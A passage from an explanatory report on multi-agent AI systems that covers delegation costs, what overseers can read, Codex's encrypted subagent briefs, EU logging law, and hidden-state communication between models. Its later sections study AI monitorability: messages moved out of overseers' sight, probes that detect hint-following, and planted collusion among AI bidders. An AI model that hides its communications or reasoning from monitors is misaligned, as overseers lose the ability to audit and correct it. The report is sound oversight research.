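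In the online shop, one subagent could search for code that uses the date function while another investigated which suppliers send ambiguous dates. Neither needs the other's result, and both may read a lot to produce a short report. But two subagents that edited the function at once could overwrite each other's work, and neither could choose the right change before the search had finished. OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before, when agents would compete to change the same thing, when the task fits into a short run, or when developers need the steps to happen in a fixed order.

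### Paying less for reading

A developer may delegate reading to a cheaper model to save money. Abrams built a team in which Fable 5 planned the work and wrote the answer, and Claude Sonnet 5 did all the web research. The team had to find the entrance fee and reservation rules of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States and check them against official pages. As a control, Abrams gave the same task to a single Fable agent with web access and told it to confirm every fact from two sources.

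The team and the single agent read about the same amount, but the team was roughly 2.5 times cheaper because Sonnet read between 84% and 98% of its text. The team was also about three times faster, because its workers looked things up in parallel while the single agent did so one at a time. A Fable agent that was not told to confirm everything cost less than the team, but it checked only one source per fact. Abrams did not run a single Sonnet agent. Since Sonnet did nearly all the team's reading, that control would have shown how much Fable's planning contributed.

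Both arrangements made the same mistake. Fable listed the ten parks from memory and included Kings Canyon, which is the twelfth largest, in place of Great Smoky Mountains. The team then researched the fees for Kings Canyon. Delegation by itself did not help, because the error was in the plan and every worker received its task from that plan. Abrams suggests having a worker check the list as well.

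Whether delegation saves money depends on how much each worker reads. If a handoff costs H, and the lead model's price per token read exceeds the worker's by d, then a worker that reads R tokens in the lead's place saves

Rd − H.

Claude Fast gives an example in which Fable 5 writes a 2,000-token brief for Sonnet 5, and Sonnet returns a 2,000-token report. At list prices, writing and reading both documents costs about $0.156. Sonnet's input price is $7 per million tokens lower than Fable's, so the handoff breaks even when Sonnet reads about 22,000 tokens. Answering a question from one web page takes less reading than that, so delegating it costs more than it saves.

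On BrowseComp, where a problem takes about 31 million tokens of reading, Claude Fast reports that a Fable orchestrator with Sonnet subagents scored 86.8% at $18.53 per problem, while Fable alone scored 90.8% at $40.56. On an easier subset with about 370,000 tokens of reading per problem, Martin found that delegation raised the cost by 60% and brought no improvement.

The break-even formula doesn't explain that second result by itself. For a problem with 370,000 tokens of reading, it would take more than 16 handoffs of this size to cancel the saving. Claude Fast lists two other costs that the formula omits. Workers on related questions may read the same pages, and each new worker starts without the stored context that makes later reading cheaper for a single agent.

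### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Anthropic's multi-agent research system is probably the best-known case for delegation. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) cites the company's 2025 result that Claude Opus 4, leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. The advantage was greatest on questions with several independent directions to explore. The lead model was stronger than its subagents, so the gain can't have come from replacing its answers with a better model's.

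The team's advantage might come from extra computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic as reporting a 15-fold increase in token use, but doesn't state the baseline. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* treats the result as evidence that teams are a way to apply more compute. That may be enough for an operator who can afford the tokens, but the comparison doesn't establish that a single agent would have failed with the same number of tokens.

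When researchers equalise budgets, delegation often does worse than a single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found single agents ahead on questions that require a chain of connected facts, when both sides could write the same amount of reasoning text. According to the researchers, a team becomes competitive as a single agent gets worse at using the information in its context.

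Kim, Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran a broader comparison. They gave up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic six kinds of task, using one single-agent design and four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work without contact and a program joins their outputs together.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another.
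- In a hybrid team, an orchestrator assigns the work and the agents can also talk to one another.

All designs had the same prompts, tools and maximum number of iterations in total. The changes are relative to the single agent's score:

| Task | Range across the four teams |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
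| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

On financial analysis, the average score rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a centralised team. A question about a merger can involve news, company filings and market data, which separate agents can examine in parallel. A single agent went through them one at a time, and its analysis was too narrow.

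The Minecraft tasks show the opposite. A single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid. For the same task, a centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary, but the other two still used up iterations and messages.

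Neither the gains nor the losses carry over directly to other systems. The researchers matched total iterations but not tokens, and they measured a coordination overhead of 58% for independent teams and 515% for hybrid ones. Some of the gain on financial tasks may therefore reflect extra work. The losses might be smaller if an operator gave every subagent a full allowance, since each team member had fewer iterations than the single agent. The two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so a 2% loss on software issues is hard to distinguish from chance.

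Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. But the benchmarks with the lowest single-agent scores, financial analysis and web research, were also among the easiest to divide. With only six benchmarks, it is difficult to separate the effect of single-agent performance from that of task structure. If the threshold holds, it would count against delegation with current models, which solve much more than the best models in the study (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The study's statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in scores, although it picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations.

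Subagents can also spread errors, because the agent that receives a report usually can't see the evidence behind it. In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

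The results behind that average differ widely between tasks. On the Minecraft tasks, independent teams failed 83% of the time and single agents 43%, a ratio of 1.9. On financial analysis, centralised teams failed 37% of the time and single agents 65%, a ratio of 0.57. The independent teams also had an unusually weak design, since the program that joined their outputs never compared them. An orchestrator that reads its subagents' reports can detect when two disagree. If the online shop's two subagents reported different date formats for the same supplier, the root agent could send one back to check before anyone changed the code.

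## What overseers can read when work is spread over several models

An orchestrator can compare its subagents' reports during the work, but anyone who investigates later depends on the records that remain. Suppose the online shop runs its coding tool itself, which makes the shop the operator and its developer the user. The agent fixes the date function with an advisor and two subagents. A month later, the shop's returns page starts to misread American dates. The page also uses the date function, but the subagent meant to find every use of it searched only the folder for order imports.

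The shop wants to know whether the main agent told the subagent to look only there or the subagent narrowed the search itself. The shop needs to change how the main agent delegates if the instructions were bad, but if they were good and the subagent followed them badly, it needs to check what subagents do.

### Existence, access and legibility

The shop might not find out because nobody recorded the brief, because the record is in a form the shop can't open, or because the brief is among so much other text that nobody finds it in time. Visibility is how much of what the system did an overseer can obtain and read, and it depends on whether records exist and whether the overseer can access them. A system can have visibility without legibility, which is how easily a reader with limited time can follow a text, and the reverse is also possible.

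Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that an agent's explanation of its own actions is worth very little in a dispute over a transaction. The shop could ask the agent why the search was so narrow and get a fluent answer, but the parties will want to know who authorised the transaction, within what limits, and what happened. A model that explains itself afterwards writes new text from whatever its context then contains, and the main agent never had the subagent's context. Neely cites a stricter standard from ValiDATA AI's submission to an Australian parliamentary committee, under which evidence is a clear record of what someone asked for, what the agent did and on what basis.

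Access is a separate problem. Claude's raw reasoning, which operators can't obtain, exists on Anthropic's servers at least while the model is working.

Overseers who can read everything that models write to each other may still not understand it. The New York laboratory Emergence put agents built on several companies' models into simulated towns, where they held roles, earned money and voted. Within days the agents began to use phrases and shorthand that nobody had given them, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report. One phrase, "the ledger remembers", appeared more than 5,000 times as a warning to other agents that their actions would stay on record. The researchers had the transcripts, but much of the conversation around the phrase could not be understood on a first reading. People did work out what the phrase meant,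 and agents living together in a simulated town have more opportunity to develop slang than a subagent working on one short task.

Even when transcripts are in plain language, there can be too much for an overseer to read. A transcript of 100,000 tokens has about 75,000 words, which take five hours to read at 250 words a minute. A main agent and three subagents with transcripts of that length would produce 20 hours of reading. A text search helps if the overseer knows what to look for, such as the command that deleted a file. In the shop's case, a search for "returns page" would show only that no agent mentioned it.

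*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures including oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene and communication between agents that drifts beyond what people can follow. The Gradient Institute prepared the paper's framework for the Australian government's industry department, but it is not government policy.

A short closing message has the opposite weakness. Anyone can follow it, but it may leave out the decision that mattered.

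### What is lost when agents divide the work

When one agent does all the work, its actions appear in order in a single transcript. Delegation spreads them over several contexts, and text usually gets shorter each time it passes from one to another. The main agent includes only part of its context when it briefs a subagent, and the subagent reports only part of what it found. The main agent then condenses the reports into one message. According to OpenAI's guide to Codex in April 2026, when many agents are running, Codex waits for all the results and returns a consolidated response.

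Suppose each summary keeps a given warning 80% of the time, independently of the others. A warning that the main agent finds passes through only the closing message, so it reaches the user 80% of the time. A warning that a subagent finds also passes through the subagent's report, so it reaches the user 64% of the time. If the subagent has its own subagent, a warning from the lowest level passes through two reports and the closing message, and reaches the user about 51% of the time (0.8³).

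An operator may be able to recover the warning from the original transcripts if someone kept them all and can tell how they fit together. According to OpenAI's guide to its Multi-agent feature, one run can span several requests to the server. The items the server returns are labelled with an agent's name, and messages between agents are also labelled with a sender and a recipient. An operator who saves everything can therefore work out which agent contacted which.

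Overseers find it harder to establish what an agent knew at a given moment. Multi-agent mode automatically turns on compaction, which separately shortens the older part of each agent's context when it gets long. In Codex, compaction produces ciphertext that the user's computer stores but can't read, according to *Codex Is Still Open Source*. After compaction, even a complete log of messages doesn't show what an agent still had in its context when it made a decision.

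Splitting work over several models can also help an overseer, because a subagent with one narrow task and a short transcript is easier to inspect than an agent that did everything in one long session, provided the overseer can read the subagent's instructions.

Who can collect the transcripts depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of deployment:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system.
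- Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them controls the whole.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

If the shop's agent asked a supplier's agent which date format it used, the shop would have the question and the answer, but it would need the supplier's agreement to get the supplier's transcript, which explains the answer. The date repair involved only the shop's own agents, so it belongs in the first tier, and the shop could in principle require full logs from all of them.

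### What builders of these systems want to see

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had other roles, such as designer or product manager.

Several of them wanted the kind of record the shop needs. One wanted to see at every moment what information an agent had when it made a decision, because "that's where some corruption could happen." Another wanted an audit log of the interactions between agents, since one event triggers the next in these systems. A third thought the user should see agents' group chats as group chats and business processes as diagrams.

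The interviewees expected users to need less detail than developers. One thought developers needed enough to isolate a bug, while users needed a clear account of how the system works and its pros and cons. Naik and colleagues conclude that these needs can conflict, because a developer's log may overwhelm a user and a simplified view may leave out what a compliance audit requires. An operator can summarize a full log for anyone who wants less detail, but can't reconstruct the log from a summary.

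The catch-22 in the title came from an interviewee who said that prospective adopters first want proof that a system works, and require transparency only later, when they depend on the system. Another said that developers usually think about transparency after something has gone wrong, when it is too late to record the failed run. All 13 interviewees had built such systems, so ordinary users and outside auditors may have different priorities.

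### How Codex's instructions to subagents became unreadable

An operator can prepare for scattered records by saving all of them. That doesn't help if the provider encrypts part of what it sends.

Until June 2026, Codex stored the main agent's instructions to its subagents as plain text in a log on the user's computer. One logged instruction was to review changes to some authentication code and report regressions. On 5 June, OpenAI merged a change into Codex's public code that encrypts these instructions in MultiAgentV2, the newer of its two delegation systems. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the change reached users three days later in version 0.138.0.

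An instruction now takes this route:

1. The main agent's model, which runs on OpenAI's servers, writes a task for a subagent.
2. The server encrypts the task and sends the ciphertext to Codex on the user's computer.
3. Codex, which has no key, stores the ciphertext and returns it unchanged when it starts the subagent.
4. The server decrypts the task, and the subagent's model receives it as plain text.

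OpenAI can therefore read the instruction, but the developer can't. The developer can still see which tools the subagent used, which commands it ran, what code it changed and what result it returned. If the subagent deletes the wrong file, the developer can see the deletion in the log but can't tell from the log whether the main agent asked for it.

Codex already encrypted its reasoning, as Anthropic does with Claude's. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, saw no real difference between Anthropic's practice and the new change to Codex. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that encrypting tasks goes further than encrypting reasoning, because reasoning stays within one model while a task sets another agent to work. The distinction matters for accountability because, in Neely's terms, the instruction is the subagent's mandate, so an investigator would want to see it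 first.

On 13 June, eight days after the merge, Remizov (2026) reported the loss of the readable record. The report, *Regression*, is issue 28058 on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's code. Remizov is chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat.

OpenAI tied GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two larger models of their generation, to the new encrypted system, and the user's setting to turn encryption off had no effect. Luna, the smallest model, kept the old system, with readable instructions. For a while, developers couldn't turn off encryption for GPT-5.5 either, but OpenAI apparently moved that model back to the readable system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. Several developers also reported handoffs that failed because the server couldn't decrypt the instruction.

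Remizov proposed to OpenAI that Codex keep a readable copy of the subagent's task in the local log while still sending the task encrypted. Codex would reject an empty copy and limit each communication to 8 KiB, or roughly 8,000 characters. Remizov built a working version that lets the developer choose encrypted instructions, encrypted instructions with a readable copy, or plain text.

In the proposal as Vaughan describes it, the main agent supplies both the encrypted instruction and the readable one. Codex can't decrypt the first to compare it with the second, so an auditor would have to trust that they match. OpenAI's server could avoid this problem by making the readable copy itself, from the same text that it encrypts.

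On 24 July, Vaughan wrote that OpenAI had told InfoWorld the protocol "remains under development". The next day, Vaughan reported in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026) that an OpenAI contributor had declined the proposed change. On 27 July, Vaughan (2026) still described the issue as open, with no official response. These accounts can all be true, because one contributor's refusal may not be the company's final decision.

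In November 2026, OpenAI's guide to Multi-agent mode still described messages between agents as encrypted, both the tasks that the main agent sends out and the reports that come back. Operators can read a subagent's task name and the text it outputs. The guide also prints the standing instructions that OpenAI adds for every agent, which operators can't change.

Operators who use this mode also lose the reasoning summaries available from a single agent. The feature covers all GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, and the guide makes no exceptions. But the guide describes OpenAI's API rather than the Codex program, so it doesn't establish whether Codex now keeps a readable copy.

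Developers can try to create their own record by telling the main agent to write a one-line summary of each task to a file before it starts a subagent, as Vaughan suggests. The agent may not comply, and the summary would be the agent's own account of the instruction, so it would have the weakness that Neely describes.

Delegation can work without this encryption. Vaughan, citing another company's guide, writes that Claude Code leaves delegated tasks readable on the user's computer. OpenAI recognises why operators want such records. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* lists telemetry that explains an agent's behaviour among the things security teams need.

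### Advice that only some models return as text

Anthropic encrypts some of the advice that its advisor tool produces, which prevents the operator from reading it. Anthropic's documentation, as of September 2026, shows the same request with two advisor models. The operator receives the advice as text when the advisor is Claude Opus 4.8, but as ciphertext when it is the newer Claude Opus 5. The operator has to return the ciphertext unchanged on the next turn, when Anthropic's server decrypts it for the working model. The working model gets the advice in plain text in both cases.

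The operator still learns that a consultation took place and what it cost. In Anthropic's sample usage record, an Opus 5 advisor wrote 1,612 tokens. The operator would be billed for all of them but couldn't read any, because the server drops the advisor's reasoning and encrypts the rest. The working model's next steps may show advice it followed, but they are less likely to show advice it ignored, which an investigator would most want to see if the advice was right.

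Operators at both companies could keep these texts readable by choosing an older or smaller model, but they then went without whatever a newer or larger one would have added.

### Copying, privacy and other possible reasons

OpenAI had confirmed the change to Codex but not explained it when The Decoder reported on it. Anthropic describes its two kinds of advisor result without explaining why they differ. Suggested motives are therefore guesses. Vaughan writes in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) that OpenAI sees the instructions as containing proprietary methods, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

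Many users suspect that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the output of a better one. Instructions that show how a strong model divides up work would be useful training data. The Decoder mentions suspicions that the Chinese company Zhipu AI distilled its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some commenters on Hacker News thought OpenAI might be more concerned about resellers, who pass customers' requests on to OpenAI and can collect the text on the way.

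The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible reason for the encryption. OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate states so that customers can send them back later and OpenAI doesn't have to store them as plain text. Privacy would explain why OpenAI sends ciphertext, but not why Codex can't also keep a readable copy on the developer's own computer, which already holds the code and the original request.

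Remizov's proposal for a readable local copy would undo much of the protection against copying, but it wouldn't require OpenAI to store any more plain text. If privacy were the only concern, OpenAI could accept the proposal with little downside. OpenAI had not agreed to it by late July, which is slight evidence that preventing copying matters more to the company than privacy, though it may just have had more urgent work.

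### What European law will require of logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that matter for monitoring the system once it is on the market and in use. Other articles generally require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

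High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. A tool that repairs a shop's date function is not high-risk, but a recruitment system normally would be. If its main agent sent subagents instructions for ranking applicants, those instructions could be central to a discrimination complaint.

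These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Vaughan's post, which gives the earlier date, appeared on 24 July, three days before the amendment came into force.

Vaughan sees a narrow gap between the Act's requirements and what Codex records. The local log has timestamps and lasts long enough, but the chain from the main agent to the subagent is opaque. It is less clear whether this would break the law. Article 12 does not mention messages between agents or say that a company must be able to read every text it logs. But Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how its users can collect, store and interpret the logs.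 A company would struggle to explain how to interpret ciphertext that only its supplier can decrypt.

The company that brings a high-risk system to market must build in logging, even if another company trained the model. A firm that builds a recruitment system on another company's model could therefore be responsible for logging decisions without having access to the instructions behind them.

Article 12 is mostly about whether records exist. Article 14, on human oversight, is closer to a legibility requirement, because the people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly.

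### Who can read what about the date function

The table below shows who can read each text from the shop's run. It assumes the advisor works like Anthropic's tool and the subagents work like those in OpenAI's Multi-agent mode. The provider's column shows which texts its servers handle in readable form. It doesn't imply that the provider stores them or that its staff look at them.

| Text | User (the developer) | Operator (the shop) | Provider |
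|---|---|---|---|
| Request, changed code and closing message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The shop's own instructions to the agent | If the shop shows them | Yes | Yes |
| Main agent's reasoning text | No | No; a summary at best, and none in OpenAI's Multi-agent mode | Yes |
| Tool calls and outputs | If the shop shows them | Yes | Yes |
| Advisor's reasoning text | No | No | Yes |
| Advice | If the shop can read and shows it | Yes from Opus 4.8, no from Opus 5 | Yes |
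| Briefs to subagents | Task name, if the shop shows it | Task name only | Yes |
| Subagents' reasoning text | No | No | Yes |
| Subagents' reports | If the shop shows them | As output text; the message to the main agent is ciphertext | Yes |

For a developer who runs Codex on a home computer, the operator's column applies.

The shop can read what the subagent wrote about its findings, as well as its search commands, which show that it looked only in the folder for order imports. But the shop has the brief only as ciphertext, so it can't tell whether the main agent set that limit. An outside auditor with all the shop's records couldn't tell either, unless the provider helped decrypt the brief.

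The shop could repeat the request with a product that leaves briefs readable, but the main agent might write a different brief the second time. Requiring every subagent to list which folders it searched and skipped would be better. The list wouldn't show which agent narrowed the search either, but with one, the developer might have noticed that the returns page was missing before the change went live.

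## Models that exchange internal states in place of text

In some research systems, one model passes the numbers it has computed directly into another, and only the last model in the chain writes any text. By contrast, when OpenAI encrypts a brief to a subagent, the brief is still text, and the company's servers can decrypt it.

### What a model computes between words

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that revise it. The vector each layer outputs is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running the model picks one token. This step discards information. If the model gives "April" 70% and "March" 30%, and the program picks "April", a second model that reads the text receives only the word "April", without the probabilities.

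Each layer also uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. The layer computes a key k and a value v for every token, and a query q for the current one. It gives each earlier token i a weight proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is the number of entries in a key, and sums the values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them.

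*Agent Primitives* (2026) assumes that a model's next output depends on its stored keys and values (its cache), not on the words that produced them. If a program copies this cache into another instance of the same model, that instance can continue as if it had read the text itself. The cache can also hold entries for steps that were never text.

### LatentMAS step by step

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system of this kind called LatentMAS. In one version, four copies of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

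1. The planner reads the question and its instructions as ordinary text.
2. Instead of picking a token, the system takes the planner's last hidden state h and feeds hW back in as the next input. The matrix W converts an output vector into the form the model expects as input. The system computes W once from the model's existing weights, so this needs no training.
3. The planner repeats this step, and each repetition adds keys and values to its cache. Accuracy was highest at about 40 to 80 repetitions.
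4. The system copies the planner's whole cache, which covers both the prompt and the wordless steps, and places it in front of the critic's own cache at every layer.
5. The critic and the refiner work in the same way. Only the solver writes text.

The results below are for Qwen3-14B. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, and MBPP+ and HumanEval+ ask for short Python functions. Each cell gives accuracy, output tokens and seconds per run.

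| Task | Single model | Team using text | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.7%; 1,118; 536 | 93.8%; 3,324; 3,729 | 95.2%; 644; 1,952 |
| MedQA | 64.7%; 1,746; 1,360 | 80.3%; 3,444; 4,142 | 80.7%; 1,841; 1,420 |
| MBPP+ | 68.5%; 1,858; 2,410 | 72.8%; 4,971; 8,728 | 75.7%; 1,621; 2,400 |
| HumanEval+ | 76.8%; 2,366; 1,084 | 81.1%; 5,934; 4,062 | 86.5%; 2,042; 1,285 |

Across nine benchmarks, this version was about four times as fast as the team using text and wrote 71% fewer tokens. It saved little or no time compared with a single model, taking about as long on the coding tasks and more than three times as long on GSM8K.

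The gains in accuracy over text are small. Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8%, but across their 24 comparisons using Qwen3 models in this arrangement, the average gain is about 1.5 points, and LatentMAS scored lower than text in four of them.

LatentMAS's advantage depended on its agents reasoning without words as well as passing caches instead of text. When Qwen3-8B agents reasoned in text but passed caches, they scored 68.0% on MBPP+, compared with 69.5% for the ordinary text team and 74.6% for full LatentMAS. They also did worse than the text team on GSM8K and MedQA.

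### Matching models of different sizes

LatentMAS requires all its agents to have the same layer structure. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects models of different sizes and families by training small networks, called fusers, between them. Both models read the same question, and one, the sharer, passes its cache to the other, the receiver.

The two models may split the question into different tokens, so the program turns each of the receiver's tokens back into characters and looks up the sharer's token for the same characters, choosing the longest if there are several. It pairs the models' last layers, then their second-to-last layers, and so on until the shallower model has no layers left. For each pair, a fuser reads both caches and computes an addition to the receiver's cache. A gate at each layer either lets the addition through or blocks it. Training adjusts only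 the fusers, leaving both models unchanged, to make the receiver better at predicting the responses in the training data.

With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, this method averaged 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than text exchange across four multiple-choice benchmarks, depending on which of three models was the sharer. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sharer, it scored 42.9% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Redux and took 0.40 seconds per question, while text exchange scored 41.0% and took 1.52 seconds.

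The caches had two advantages in this comparison. In the text version, the sharer had to describe the necessary background knowledge in one sentence without giving the answer, but a cache could carry information about the answer. The cache version also used fusers trained for the exchange, with no equivalent training in the text version.

Exchanging internal states can also transfer capability. With the larger Qwen3-4B as the sharer and a more elaborate fuser, the receiver's score on MMLU-Redux rose from 35.5% to 62.8%, compared with 71.4% for Qwen3-4B alone.

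Two 2026 papers extended these methods. *Think Before You Speak* blends the caches of Qwen3 models of different sizes without a trained adapter, provided the caches have the same dimensions. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained adapters for six sharer-receiver pairs of Qwen3 models. When both models had the question, every pair did better with adapters than with text exchange on all three benchmarks used in training, with less estimated computation. An adapter from a Mistral model to a Qwen model also did better than text exchange on those benchmarks.

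Speed may be the more dependable benefit. *HyLaT* (2026) describes a system whose agents exchange both internal states and text. When the agents used only text, they were slightly more accurate but needed many more tokens and much more time.

These results don't show how such systems would do on the long coding tasks that agents now handle. The models that Zou, Fu and their colleagues used had at most 14 billion parameters, and the coding tests involved writing single functions. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) lists code generation by several agents, each with a different part of the specification, source files or tests, as future work.

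### Whether the receiver uses the message

A higher score doesn't prove that the receiver used the sender's reasoning. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving LatentMAS's final agent a cache that the earlier agents had produced for a different question. If the final agent normally relied on the earlier agents' reasoning about its question, its accuracy should have dropped.

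On MedQA, Qwen3-8B scored 75.2% with a cache about the question it was answering and 74.8% with a cache about a different question. Replacing every number in the cache with zero lowered the score by 14.7 points. The agent evidently needed a well-formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about. In seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the researchers ruled out a difference of more than 2.8 points between right and wrong caches.

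The result was very different when only the sender had the necessary facts. Cheng and colleagues created lists that paired four made-up names with four made-up words, showed each list only to the sender, and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. Qwen3-8B was right every time with the correct cache and 11% of the time with a cache from another list. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, but the receiver tended to follow the wrong list.

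The same test detected no transfer of private facts through one of Cache-to-Cache's released fusers. The receiver answered correctly about 23% of the time with either cache. Fu and colleagues designed the method for pairs of models that both read the question, so this result shows a limit of the method and doesn't contradict their benchmark scores.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found more mixed results with LatentMAS. On 60 competition mathematics problems, messages passed as internal states raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, but messages about other problems still raised it by 8.3 points. With so few problems, it is uncertain how much of the gain depends on what the messages contain.

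Chen and colleagues similarly found that performance depended on what the receiver already had. They deleted parts of a cache that one copy of Qwen3-4B passed to another. When the receiver also had the question, it scored 88.3% on GSM8K with 10 of the cache's 288 parts, compared with 91.7% with the full cache. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts.

Hidden messages therefore seem to carry the most information when one agent knows something the other doesn't, which is also the usual reason to delegate. In the online shop, the subagent had searched files that the main agent had not opened, and its report is one of the texts an investigator would most want to read.

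### What is left to inspect

An operator can save the models' caches. Qwen3-4B stores about 74,000 numbers for each token or wordless step, so 40 wordless steps leave about three million. With those and the model's weights, the operator could rerun the receiver with a different cache, as Cheng and colleagues did, and see whether the result changes. This can show that a message affected the outcome, but not what it meant.

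The operator also can't read a message to check whether it contains a customer's personal data. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could improve privacy because it exposes less text. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* warns against relying on this, since hidden states may encode sensitive information that people can't read.

LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes text from the same context. The next agent still receives the hidden states, so the text is a parallel answer rather than a translation of the message. Zou and colleagues checked the debug text for 100 GSM8K answers. It was correct for 77 of the 80 right answers and contained errors for 18 of the 20 wrong ones. They conclude that the text is a reliable guide.

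That conclusion is too strong, because a hard problem can cause errors in both the text and the hidden steps, even if the errors are different. For the other two wrong answers, someone reading the debug text would have noticed no mistakes. Writing the debug text also uses tokens that LatentMAS is supposed to save.

Other methods translate the hidden states themselves, as safety researchers also do with the internal activity of ordinary models. One of them, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to a hidden state and lists the tokens that receive the highest probability. The result is an estimate, because the model never chose those tokens. A study of hidden reasoning within a single model shows that the method's usefulness depends on the task.

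### Monitoring reasoning that is not in text

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared written and hidden reasoning in versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model (*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*). They added hints to some questions, such as a remark from the user that the answer is probably 1020, and trained the models further to often rely on the hints. Monitors had to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer.

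In mathematics, written reasoning often exposed the hint's influence. The final answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 4% of the other cases. On commonsense questions, a model can write plausible support for almost any answer, and written reasoning gave the monitors no advantage.

The same was true of translations of hidden reasoning. On math problems, the logit lens often recovered numbers from the calculation, and monitors trained on its output did about as well as monitors that read written reasoning. On commonsense questions, the logit lens produced mostly unreadable fragments, and a decoder trained to put the hidden steps into words gave the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every step.

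The best monitor in most cases was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states as it gives its answer. Ferreira and colleagues measured monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of hint-following than to a random other case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. These are the results on question sets that the monitors had not been trained on, with two kinds of hidden reasoning, CODI and SIM-CoT:

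| Reasoning | Monitor | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Reads the text | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Written | Probe | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Hidden (CODI) | Probe | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Hidden (SIM-CoT) | Probe | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Hidden reasoning is therefore not always harder to monitor. With CODI, a probe did better on commonsense questions than a monitor that read written reasoning. But the study covers one small model and one behaviour that the researchers induced. A probe also needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so it can't reveal anything nobody thought to train it for. Even if the shop had had a probe for disobeyed instructions, it could not have used the probe to find out which folders the main agent had named.

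In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) detected planted collusion between AI bidders in a simulated auction. The average AUROC was 0.993 when the bidders used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. However, some of the collusion was in text, and the monitor could compare each decision with a matched control.

Probes also require access to the model's internal states. A provider has that access, as does an operator who runs an open-weight model, but a user or outside auditor who receives only the final text does not.

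### Research systems and products

The systems in this section that exchange hidden states are all research systems. The products described earlier, such as OpenAI's Multi-agent mode and Anthropic's advisor tool, pass text between models. There is no public evidence here of a deployed product that passes hidden reasoning between models, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because a provider that runs both models on its own servers could switch from text to hidden states without changing anything its customers receive.

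## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a checker

Most of the checkers described so far do not change the base model's weights. If a verifier rejects the agent's date fix for the online shop, the agent will write its next fix in the same way as before. Developers can also train the base model on a checker's verdicts, as DeepSeek did with its proof verifier. The model writes several answers to a question, the checker scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

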